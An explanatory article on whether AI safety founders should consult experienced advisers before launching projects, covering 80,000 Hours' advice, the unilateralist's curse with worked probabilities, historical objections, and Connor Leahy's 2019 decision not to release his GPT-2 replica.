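# Consulting experienced people before launching an AI safety project

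## What does the advice to consult experienced people say?

The consultation norm is a common expectation in AI safety that people will ask experienced researchers, organisers or funders about a project before starting it. Supporters want experienced people to catch hazards that a newcomer would miss. Critics think the norm lets a few well-connected people decide which projects happen.

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Its projects include research groups, software tools, training fellowships, policy institutes and public campaigns. A single publication can also count as a project, since nobody can take it back once it is out. The founders who start these projects range from established researchers to newcomers with a website. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, works with video creators. The resulting videos include "This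 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Safety advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. A founder with that kind of reach can shape what many people first hear about AI safety.

Much of the field's money, and many of its habits, come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the best ways to do good. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and then increased its giving considerably, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit in the movement, gives career advice and points readers towards AI risk. Many founders therefore got their career advice, grants and professional friends from the same movement, and picked up its worries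 about accidental harm.

### The 80,000 Hours article

The fullest written version of the norm is Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel's *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018), which 80,000 Hours published and has since revised. Its reasoning starts from 80,000 Hours' own career advice, which sends people to important and neglected problems. Those are also the problems where a careless approach does the most damage, according to 80,000 Hours' announcement, *New article* (2018). People who are among the first to work on a problem have an outsized influence on its reputation, on who joins later, and on early decisions that are hard to undo.

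The concern is downside risk, the chance that a project leaves the world or the field worse off than if the founder had never started it. This harm is hard to see because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who starts first aid on an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't call because someone seems to have taken charge. The student appears to help, but the patient gets worse care than a doctor would have given.

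80,000 Hours describes six ways to cause this kind of harm. A founder may make a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. A public failure can damage the reputation of everyone in the field, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did for effective altruism. A project can take money and staff from better ones, discourage others from trying the same thing, or make a growing group harder to coordinate. It can also lock a field into a poor approach. 80,000 Hours gives itself as an example, because early publicity tied it to "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate), and many people still think this is its main recommendation.

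People who work on catastrophic risks have particular reason to avoid creating information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Suppose a newcomer learns that a new technology could cause a catastrophe if used as a weapon. The natural response is to warn the public so that policymakers have to act, but the warning may also bring the technology to the attention of people who want such a weapon. Newcomers often don't know which details are sensitive, and more experienced colleagues may be able to tell them.

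80,000 Hours recommends that founders discuss a project with other informed people in the field and, if possible, try to reach a shared view of its value. If "a significant minority" still expects significant harm, it advises the founder not to go ahead. This is meant to avoid the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, so harmful projects start too often.

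80,000 Hours doesn't say how large a significant minority is, and earlier in the same article it sets a different threshold, advising founders to hold back when "most" of their field would disagree. Among ten informed people, three objections might be enough under the first wording, while the second would require six. 80,000 Hours also tells founders to gather many views, because a large group of laypeople may well judge better than a few specialists, and to give more weight to people's record on similar decisions than to superficial signs of expertise. This advice is much broader than the familiar short version, in which a founder asks a few senior researchers and funders.

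### Limits on the advice

An objection only counts towards stopping a project if the objector thinks the project is harmful. Some people will always find a given idea unexciting, and 80,000 Hours says that their lack of interest is not much of a reason to drop it, particularly if they haven't thought about it for long. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because 80,000 Hours counts so many things as harms. They include the risk that visible, mediocre work will damage a small field's reputation, and the loss of money and staff from better projects. An adviser who merely finds a project weak can therefore present almost any doubt as a concern about harm.

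The amount of vetting should also grow with the stakes. Someone who campaigns for a major change in government policy needs much more vetting than someone who runs a few events at a university. People can follow their own unusual views in private discussions and small test projects. Scrutiny should increase as a project succeeds, but 80,000 Hours observes that it tends to decrease, because people become more reluctant to criticise a successful leader.

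80,000 Hours also generally suggests working in an area for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes or independent project there, and longer in very technical areas. It makes exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19. Those years are partly for learning and partly for meeting the advisers the procedure requires. It adds that people who struggle to build such a network may do better to stay with safer problems and methods. So a founder without connections has a reason not to launch a risky project, even if the idea is good.

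The advice leaves room for unpopular ideas. 80,000 Hours says that anyone who wants a significant impact must take some bets against conventional wisdom, and that people who defer too much never do anything new. It separates a person's "impressions" from their "all-considered view". A founder's impression might be that a campaign will help, but after learning that most informed people expect it to backfire, the founder might conclude, all things considered, that it probably will. High-stakes action should generally follow the all-considered view. The founder should still form and voice impressions, because members who only repeat one another give a group no independent judgements to combine.

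The article gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients' lives by cleaning their hands. His colleagues came to regard him as a crank, the hospital demoted him, and thousands of patients died of infection before later researchers proved him right. 80,000 Hours concludes that Semmelweis should have communicated more clearly and kept better relations with colleagues, which may be true, but the experienced people around him were also wrong about handwashing.

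### Why AI policy counts as fragile

In a fragile field, a single bad project can set back everyone else's work. 80,000 Hours contrasts such fields with global health, a large and widely accepted field where people can often measure success. Fields are more fragile when they are new and have no settled reputation or direction, or when nobody can tell whether the work is succeeding. Without a consensus among experts, outsiders tend to judge a problem by the people who work on it. Opponents may seize on one group's error to discredit the rest, and sensitive information may leak. A field that is already doing unexpectedly well is also fragile, because a random shock is more likely to pull it down than push it up.

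By these standards, 80,000 Hours thinks that AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and a central task is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict. 80,000 Hours bases this judgement on general features of the field and gives no count of AI policy projects that did harm. The judgement can also go out of date, because disputes over legitimacy and the lack of a reputation should matter less as the field becomes established, though the difficulty of measuring success and the conflicts of interest between groups could last indefinitely.

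The worry is strongest for campaigns, because first impressions on a large audience are hard to reverse. Gabriel Alfour devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign about the danger of extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that many policy experts objected to the campaign's topics before it began. Alfour thinks that most policymakers had never heard of the danger, and that policy organisations cared too much about looking respectable. If that diagnosis is right, caution about first impressions also has a downside, because it leaves policymakers unaware of the danger.

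### A talk from 2018 and a guide from 2026

Eleven days after the article came out, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave a talk on the same subject at the Effective Altruism Global conference. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Accidental harm* lists both the article and the talk in a short reading list that runs to 2020. The later items include a post by Samuel Hilton on managing risk in policy work and a philosophy paper by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea on counterproductive altruism.

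Dalton and Vollmer shared the concern about AI policy but put more weight on improving projects than on stopping them. Founders can avoid many of the harms, so Dalton wanted them to ask how to do a project well instead of treating feedback as a yes or a no. The two suggested writing a one-page summary so that a reply takes little time, and allowing a week or two to get over a negative one. Vollmer admitted asking for a lot of feedback and then carrying on with the original plan. Where the unilateralist's curse applies, Dalton preferred a majority vote to unanimity, which would block too much. They also noted that new projects build skills and produce information that others can use. Less reassuringly, Dalton joked that being in the room was already a good sign, which treated attending a movement conference as a rough proxy for good judgement.

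Founders now get a rather different message from a guide on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. Luc Brinkman, who runs the AI safety course provider Lens Academy, began publishing it with co-authors in March 2026 and planned five posts. They borrow their method from technology startups: build something rough, put it in front of users quickly, and abandon it quickly if it fails. They write impact as a product:

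Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

Adoption is how much people use or engage with the work, and effectiveness is the impact per unit of adoption. Startup methods help mainly with adoption. If effectiveness is negative, every additional user makes the result worse, so a more skilled entrepreneur does more damage.

The guide's opening post warns that very good and very bad AI safety projects can closely resemble each other, and that a bias to action can be a really bad idea because of the unilateralist's curse. It also suggests that founders may avoid looking hard at the possibility of harm because they find it so frightening. The guide leaves its discussion of the curse to the final post, but as of 17 September 2026, Brinkman's forum page listed neither the fourth post nor the fifth. Founders who followed the guide therefore had the encouragement and the warning, but not the promised advice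 on how to act on the warning.

The third post, *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, comes closest to a view on consultation. Brinkman and co-authors (2026) write that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to have an impact. The post tells founders to assess the particular arguments when experts disagree. That gives advisers a smaller role than 80,000 Hours does, because an argument that doesn't convince the founder counts for little, however many people make it.

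The guide and the older advice are compatible for projects that a founder can reverse. Releasing a rough tool to twelve users lets a founder learn something and will rarely do much harm, and 80,000 Hours also exempts small tests from heavy vetting. The two conflict over projects that allow no second attempt, such as releasing hazardous information or running a campaign that reaches millions of people at once. User feedback on these projects arrives too late, so any useful warning has to come before launch.

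### Four things a founder might be asking for

People who argue about this advice often mean different requests by "consult". For example, a founder planning a series of videos about extinction risk might write to an experienced campaigner.

A founder may want to know whether anyone has tried the project before or is about to, and gives up little independence by asking. 80,000 Hours recommends such questions partly because merely announcing a project can discourage others. The answers may lead two groups to merge, or reveal that an earlier attempt failed for reasons no outsider could know.

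A founder who requests criticism goes further by asking for the strongest case against the videos. The founder then judges that case on its merits, and might rewrite a script, change the audience or decide the critic is mistaken. The critic's seniority matters little if the founder can check the argument.

Deference means acting on another person's judgement without being convinced by the reasons. The founder still believes the videos would help, but cancels them because the advisers expect harm. The stopping rule in the 80,000 Hours article requires this, and the organisation introduces it as "a special case of when to defer". A decent argument for deferring is that the founder's confidence may itself be the error. In a forum comment, however, Brinkman endorses the objection that opinions borrowed in this way lack the detail that produced them, so they guide action poorly and do not change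 correctly when new evidence arrives. Brinkman adds that people who always defer never become experts themselves.

Neither 80,000 Hours nor the 2018 speakers tell founders to treat an adviser's approval as a condition of starting. Under the 80,000 Hours rule, it takes several people who expect real harm to stop a project, so a bored or silent adviser has no effect. If the founder needed permission, an unanswered email would be enough to stop it. Consultation and permission become much harder to tell apart when the campaigner who receives the email also advises the fund that would pay for the videos.

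## Why might one founder's own judgement not be enough?

In the unilateralist's curse, the decision falls to the most optimistic person. This can affect even careful founders who are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calculates how strong this effect is.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the discovery becomes widely known.

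The real examples that Bostrom and colleagues give fit their argument imperfectly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but nothing in the example shows that any of them considered doing so and decided against it. The hydrogen bomb fits better. Probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism because its staff thought secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether that was a mistake.

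### How the errors add up

Suppose N people are considering the same project. Its true value, V*, is positive if the project helps and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*, and each person's estimate equals V* plus an independent random error. Everyone cares only about the common good, so each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

Now suppose the project is harmful. A person correctly holds back if their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means smaller than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one person holds back is then F(−V*), and the chance that all N do is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody goes ahead, so the probability of a launch is:

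P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues draw each person's error in judging a project's value from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the project's true value, V*, is −1, the harm is as large as a typical error. F(1), the probability that an error is below 1, is about 0.84, so a single person launches the project 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

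| People able to act | Chance that a harmful project starts (V* = −1) | Chance that a good project starts (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | over 99% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% |

Nobody in this group is selfish, and nobody is less competent than the rest. Extra people make it less likely that a good project goes undone, and much more likely that a harmful one goes ahead. (If any one person can block a project, the same mathematics works in reverse.)

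The chance that someone launches a harmful project depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors in judging it. With five people, the chance is 11% if V* = −2 but about 95% if V* = −0.1. The curse is therefore worst where people judge badly. This is a reason to take it seriously in AI policy, where success is hard to measure and founders get little chance to correct their judgement.

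Auction theorists call a closely related effect the winner's curse. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, the most optimistic one wins, and the winner tends to overpay even if the bidders' average estimate is right. Unlike bidders, the people in the model want what is best for everyone, but they are still prone to this error when the highest estimate decides. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 above the true value, and the highest of ten about 1.5. The average of the estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, so a larger group judges better if it pools its estimates, but is more likely to act mistakenly if any member can act alone.

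A founder with no rivals faces a version of this problem too. 80,000 Hours points out that the plan a person ranks first is usually worse than it looks, because a plan can rank first on merit or because the person greatly overestimated it. A founder who made the errors described above and picked the best-looking of ten equally good ideas would overrate it by about 1.5 on average. Other people can correct this if they haven't made the same error.

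### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They can do this by sharing information, adjusting their own estimates or deferring to others about whether to act.

Sharing information works best when it is possible. If the five people in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would launch the harmful project about 1% of the time instead of 58%. But discussion takes time, and people may not know who else is considering the same step. Telling the others about a dangerous discovery may itself be the disclosure they need to decide on. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

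A founder who can't consult anyone can still adjust their own estimate, as sensible bidders do at auctions when they offer less than they think an item is worth. The founder can ask how good the project would be if everyone else who could start it had decided not to. The founder's choice changes whether the project happens only in that case, and the others' reluctance is then evidence that the founder is too optimistic.

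Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in one example, where the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow a standard normal distribution. A single person should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only on one above about 1. With four people, the higher threshold cuts the chance of launching the harmful project from 50% to about 9%, while a good project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time. But each person needs to know how many others could act, how large the errors are, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Founders rarely know any of this, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations.

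*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a game-theory post, also uses the HIV example to explain a trap in this reasoning. A scientist wants to publish, but decides that if nobody else would, publishing is probably a bad idea, and stays silent. If all the scientists reason this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, so their silence is no evidence that publishing is a bad idea. Scientists with a favourable impression can avoid this trap by publishing only some of the time, at random.

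Suppose fifteen scientists can each publish a paper, and each one's impression of whether it is good or harmful is right 75% of the time. If good and harmful papers are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, then under the post's formula, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper would then be published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression and less than 2% if they took a majority vote. In this case, private caution helps, but much less than talking to the other scientists.

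People don't reliably make even a rough adjustment for what others might know. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. The people who could impose a risky event shared a goal but had different information. They often acted when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. In general, people acted too often, but fear of sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced this tendency when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The experiments used hypothetical scenarios and economic games, so they are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size among real founders.

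Bostrom and colleagues sum up deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even deferring to an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the five people could decide, the chance of a harmful launch would fall back to 16%, the same as for one person. More realistically, people could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. If the five held a real vote, they would start the harmful project about 3% of the time.

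Scientists have occasionally done something similar without a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

The consultation norm mostly combines sharing information with deferring to others when deciding what to do. Founders share information by discussing a project with informed people, and they defer by following the "significant minority" rule from 80,000 Hours, which is a stricter test than a majority vote. Acting on an "all-considered view" also means adjusting somewhat to other people's opinions, but mainly to those the founder has heard. Bostrom and colleagues would have the founder adjust even without hearing from anyone, so a founder could follow their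 principle without consulting at all.

The vote described in the 2016 article is among people who could carry out the project themselves, while under the consultation norm, founders ask experienced people who may be unwilling or unable to do so. The article raises the possibility of including everyone competent enough to judge, but leaves the question open.

A founder can benefit from criticism without deferring to anyone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult step correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten avoid a harmful step is only about 35%. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%, and each organisation would still make its own decision.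 The 3% is an assumption, and even at that rate a harmful step would go ahead about a quarter of the time.

### Two AI safety projects

The formula applies only when several people can each act without the others' consent, share an aim, and make independent errors. The project's value must also not depend on who carries it out. Some projects meet these conditions much better than others.

Suppose a safety researcher discovers a simple way to remove the safeguards from widely used AI models. Publishing it would help developers fix the weakness, but it would also help criminals. Other researchers may have found the same method and kept quiet, and any of them could post it online in minutes. Most of them probably want to prevent harm, but one publication by anyone would have almost the same effect as several.

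The assumption that the researchers judge independently is weak, because they have read many of the same papers and may trust the same people. If they all make the same error, the chance that at least one of five publishes is no higher than the chance that a single researcher would, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion.

The model still fits this case fairly well and gives the researcher a good reason to ask others first. The difficulty is asking without spreading the method. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the article, suggests imagining how others would vote on the release if they already knew the details.

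Now suppose the same researcher wants to found a group to study such weaknesses. Other people may share the aim and could found one too, but a group's value depends heavily on who runs it, so there is no single V* for everyone to estimate. One group also doesn't make the next one pointless. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone who had recently started one and admits to bias, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb the available talent.

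Other people's inaction is also weaker evidence in this case that a project is bad. Nine researchers who haven't founded a group may just like their jobs. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, research roles often bring more status and pay than founding something, which would keep people from starting even good projects.

A founder of a research group can't act entirely alone, because the group needs staff and usually a funder. This is only a partial safeguard, since a founder who can approach several funders needs only one of them to be optimistic about the project. A weak group can close, though, unlike a published method, which nobody can withdraw.

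A new group can still be unsafe. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* says the problem can be worse when it matters who acts, because people with poor judgement are more likely both to start a bad project and to run it badly. So the founder should still ask others about downside risk and about their own suitability, since other people may know something the founder doesn't. But the formula is not a reason to cancel the group because several advisers would not have started it.

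A public campaign falls in between. Its quality depends on who runs it, but the public forms a first impression only once. Timing can also be a problem. Even if ten organisations agree that a campaign will eventually be worthwhile, the one that expects the right moment soonest decides when it begins, and that may be too early for all of them.

### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many advances began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and Bostrom and colleagues say it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have left the world better off.

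The 2016 article gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have favoured release. That reply justifies Ellsberg's leak, but it also lets anyone who dislikes a result look for different voters.

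In a more awkward example from the 2013 draft, the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this "embarrassing for our argumentation", although a footnote questioned whether the case fitted their model. The published article leaves Galileo out.

Both versions contain two replies to the historical objection. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong, especially if the successes were rarer but larger. Or people may once have deferred to authority so much that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. The draft adds that humanity may simply have been lucky that science, in effect one large gamble, turned out well.

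According to Bostrom and colleagues' draft, what people should do today depends on which reply is right. If the mavericks were lucky, people should still follow the principle. If the curse was making up for too much conformity, and that conformity persists, then lifting the curse without also reducing the conformity could make things worse.

The published article has more examples of the problem than the draft, but less about how the principle could fail. It keeps a short warning that the principle would worsen any existing bias against independent action, but drops the comparison and the reply about luck. It also drops a section on how the principle might strengthen groups that are already powerful, and moves Ellsberg from there to the discussion of history. The new examples include the Asilomar pause, vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist whose decision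 to tell colleagues about nuclear chain reactions set off Britain's atomic bomb project. The formula and thresholds are unchanged.

Bostrom and colleagues think science may no longer have much bias against independence, since it now rewards originality. Hornbein (2020) disagrees in the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, arguing that people still face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the loss of funding, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein thinks the dangers are already widely understood in areas such as weapons technology, so opponents of a project should argue from specific harms rather than from a general rule of caution.

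That is a fair demand to make of an adviser, but Hornbein's historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. A reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that the curse requires a shared aim, which Galileo and the Church did not have. The same reply applies to the examples of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, because their opponents wanted something different. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had themselves taken part in what the papers revealed.

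Semmelweis, also on Hornbein's list, is harder to dismiss, because the doctors who rejected handwashing presumably wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing on his own ward at little risk, and a rule against large, irreversible gambles would not have stopped him. According to the same comment, the curse is a bigger concern within effective altruism, because similar aims brought most of its members together. If so, the historical mavericks are a poor guide to disputes between AI safety founders and their advisers, but only where both want the same thing.

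In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but questions how often it matters. Armstrong is a friendly critic whose earlier work on the game theory of the curse appears in the 2013 draft. Many institutions already catch optimists' mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless.

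Armstrong would worry about the curse mainly where the chance of extreme harm is small, regulation is weak, or a technology is new, and gives future AI as an example of all three. These conditions describe the technology, but projects meant to make it safer vary a great deal. If a new research group does poor work, reviewers can criticise it and funders can stop paying for it. Once the method for removing safeguards is public, developers can try to repair their models, but they can't stop people from using the method in the meantime.

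## What can experienced advisers catch before a launch?

Advisers help most with hazards that nobody has published, because founders can read published research on their own. Different hazards go unpublished for different reasons.

A public warning about sensitive information could itself cause harm. An adviser may recognise that a draft contains the one detail a would-be attacker lacks, but saying so openly would draw attention to it. Samuel Hilton, whose 2019 post on risk in policy work is on the *Accidental harm* reading list, argues that campaigners may help start a race to build a new technology by telling governments that it is within reach and would give its owner a decisive advantage. He would rather they spoke of an "AI gold rush" than an "AI arms race". Warning an official is less dangerous if they already know about the hazard.

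Failed attempts go unreported because staff move on and unproductive meetings give them little to write up. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, is an exception. It spent a year in talks with British policymakers, came up with hundreds of policy options, and reported afterwards that some of its proposals were premature because academics did not yet agree on what the problem was.

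Advisers also have knowledge that seems too ordinary to publish. A commenter on Hilton's post whose job included designing policy often heard from campaigners asking for something that cost a few thousand pounds. The campaigners assumed that a small request was easier to grant, but the commenter rarely had the time or opportunity to design a policy costing less than £10 million. Hilton's example is a proposal to lobby governments to spend more aid money on malaria nets. Nets are a good use of private donations partly because net programmes are short of funding. Hilton says tuberculosis treatment is more effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for it. A successful campaign could therefore move public money from a better programme to a worse one.

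Advisers who talk to many groups may also know that another team is about to launch the same project or finish research that would change the plan. They usually learned this in confidence, so they may only be able to suggest waiting or offer to introduce the two teams.

Damage to shared relationships is hard for a newcomer to detect, even afterwards. Officials, donors and journalists may judge a small field by the first few people they meet from it. Hilton points out that founders rarely learn that a pitch went badly, because senior figures who lose interest seldom meet them again. Colleagues may hear about it, but they can't publish an official's complaint without making the relationship worse. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, adds the risk of "taking up the space", where later groups may have to work through the group that reached policymakers first. A forum commenter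 who knew several grantmakers' methods doubted this, arguing that policymakers already hear from so many groups that one more hardly matters.

Bergal's point appears in *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, a short list that Michael Aird wrote for people concerned with the very long-term future. Aird's own entries include bad first impressions, issues that become partisan, and "sticky" framings that are hard to replace once they catch on. An adviser may remember how officials reacted to a certain phrase, or know that a proposal is more likely to become partisan just before an election. Little of this is in print because the evidence is thin, since nobody can count the officials who would have listened to a different first pitch.

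Hilton calls the post a collection of opinions and anecdotes, and none of its examples is a launched campaign that did documented harm. It does offer a useful test, which is whether the problem an adviser raises could make a good project harmful. A land value tax would burden some pensioners, but nearly every policy leaves some people worse off, so that alone is a poor reason to drop it. A campaign for slower-growing breeds of chicken is different, because Hilton thinks the change might greatly improve or greatly reduce the birds' welfare.

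Hilton also thinks most policy risks come from how people promote an idea, and that many people worry too much about these risks. Some researchers were afraid to suggest any policy, although hardly anyone listens to a researcher without a platform. Hilton, posting as weeatquince (2022), extended this concern to funding in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, and argued that the fund asked for policy proposals but appeared to support new ones very rarely or never.

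### A student's copy of GPT-2

The best-documented AI case began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and held back the largest, which had about 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

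Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own copy of the largest version. He had never worked with this kind of model, and the project took him about 200 hours. Google gave him free computing through a programme for researchers. In June he announced in a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, that he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a much longer essay, he set out his reasons and asked readers to argue with them.

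*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on interviews with many of the people involved. Leahy distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more tempting to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary". He emailed OpenAI when he published the essay, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu.

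The call lasted about an hour. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away better informed and more worried about the harm. He no longer thought of OpenAI as a faceless giant, but he still planned to release the model.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on making superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that the direct effects of a release would probably not be very bad, but he worried about the example it would set. A laboratory might one day build something truly dangerous and need time to check it. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make such caution normal, and if others undercut or mocked the first developer to try it, later developers would learn to rush their releases.

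That argument changed Leahy's mind at once. He did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. Six days after the essay, he announced that he would keep the model private, although he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. Clark, who had a similar purpose, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one.

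The conversations also exposed a mistake in Leahy's work. With OpenAI's help, he found that his model was far weaker than the original, GPT-2. Researchers measure such models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On WikiText2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Leahy's model scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. The gap was wider on two other tests, at 109.47 against 8.63 and 202.29 against 36.51. Leahy had mixed test material into his training data and used measures he did not fully understand. He concluded that his model was probably less dangerous than the small one OpenAI had already released.

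The advisers found a technical error and raised a consideration that Leahy had missed, but the model he withheld was too weak to pose much danger. Leahy wrote that when he learned of its weakness, he thought he might as well release it, and he called the decision to hold back "mostly symbolic". He still saw some risk, because the faults looked easy to fix and someone could have used his model as a shortcut to a better one.

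### Argument or attention?

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what had persuaded Leahy. One commenter thought he gave way because important people had treated him with respect, and expected that he would have released his copy of the model out of spite if strangers had made the same argument with insults. The commenter also noted that the copy had turned out to be a failure, so refusing to publish on principle may have been the best way left for him to look good.

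The original poster replied that an hour with friendly people from a famous company had not changed Leahy's decision, which is odd if he wanted attention. Leahy had also read every comment and message he received and answered many of the comments in substance, including some that were mostly snide. The first commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that respect had made Leahy willing to listen but that someone probably still had to supply the argument.

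The narrower claim fits the evidence better. But the failed OpenAI call is a weaker test than it looks, because Leahy greatly admired the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If status swayed him, Shlegeris may have had more of it than Clark did. Still, the argument was new to Leahy and matches the reason he gave for his decision, and readers can judge it without knowing who made it.

Commenters also disagreed about whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing anything. That would have been more cooperative, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public announcement. Leahy was an unknown student, and he got the decisive conversation by threatening to release the model on a fixed date. This complicates the advice that founders should consult early and privately.

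### What did holding back achieve?

On 22 August, about seven weeks after Leahy's planned release date, two graduates of Brown University published a working copy of the largest GPT-2. In their announcement, *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could do this, many others could too. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. They also argued that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed access to them.

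Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had emailed the GPT-2 researchers several times with technical questions and got no answer. They never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team, according to Shevlane. Their sponsor, Google's computing team, did give them one piece of advice. It had supplied the computing power for both replications, and after the publicity around Leahy it asked the pair to release theirs quietly, because it did not want journalists to report that Google was handing out "lots of dangerous compute".

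In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users steer its output more precisely. Its researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other groups together, but not OpenAI. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

Leahy's restraint therefore delayed public access by about seven weeks at most, and probably less, since his copy was so poor. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's wider effort delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months. Several companies cooperated, though not always because they agreed about the danger. The Israeli firm AI21 thought OpenAI overrated the risk but followed its lead out of respect. Hugging Face, which builds language software, felt that releasing a large copy would be unfair to OpenAI after borrowing so much from it.

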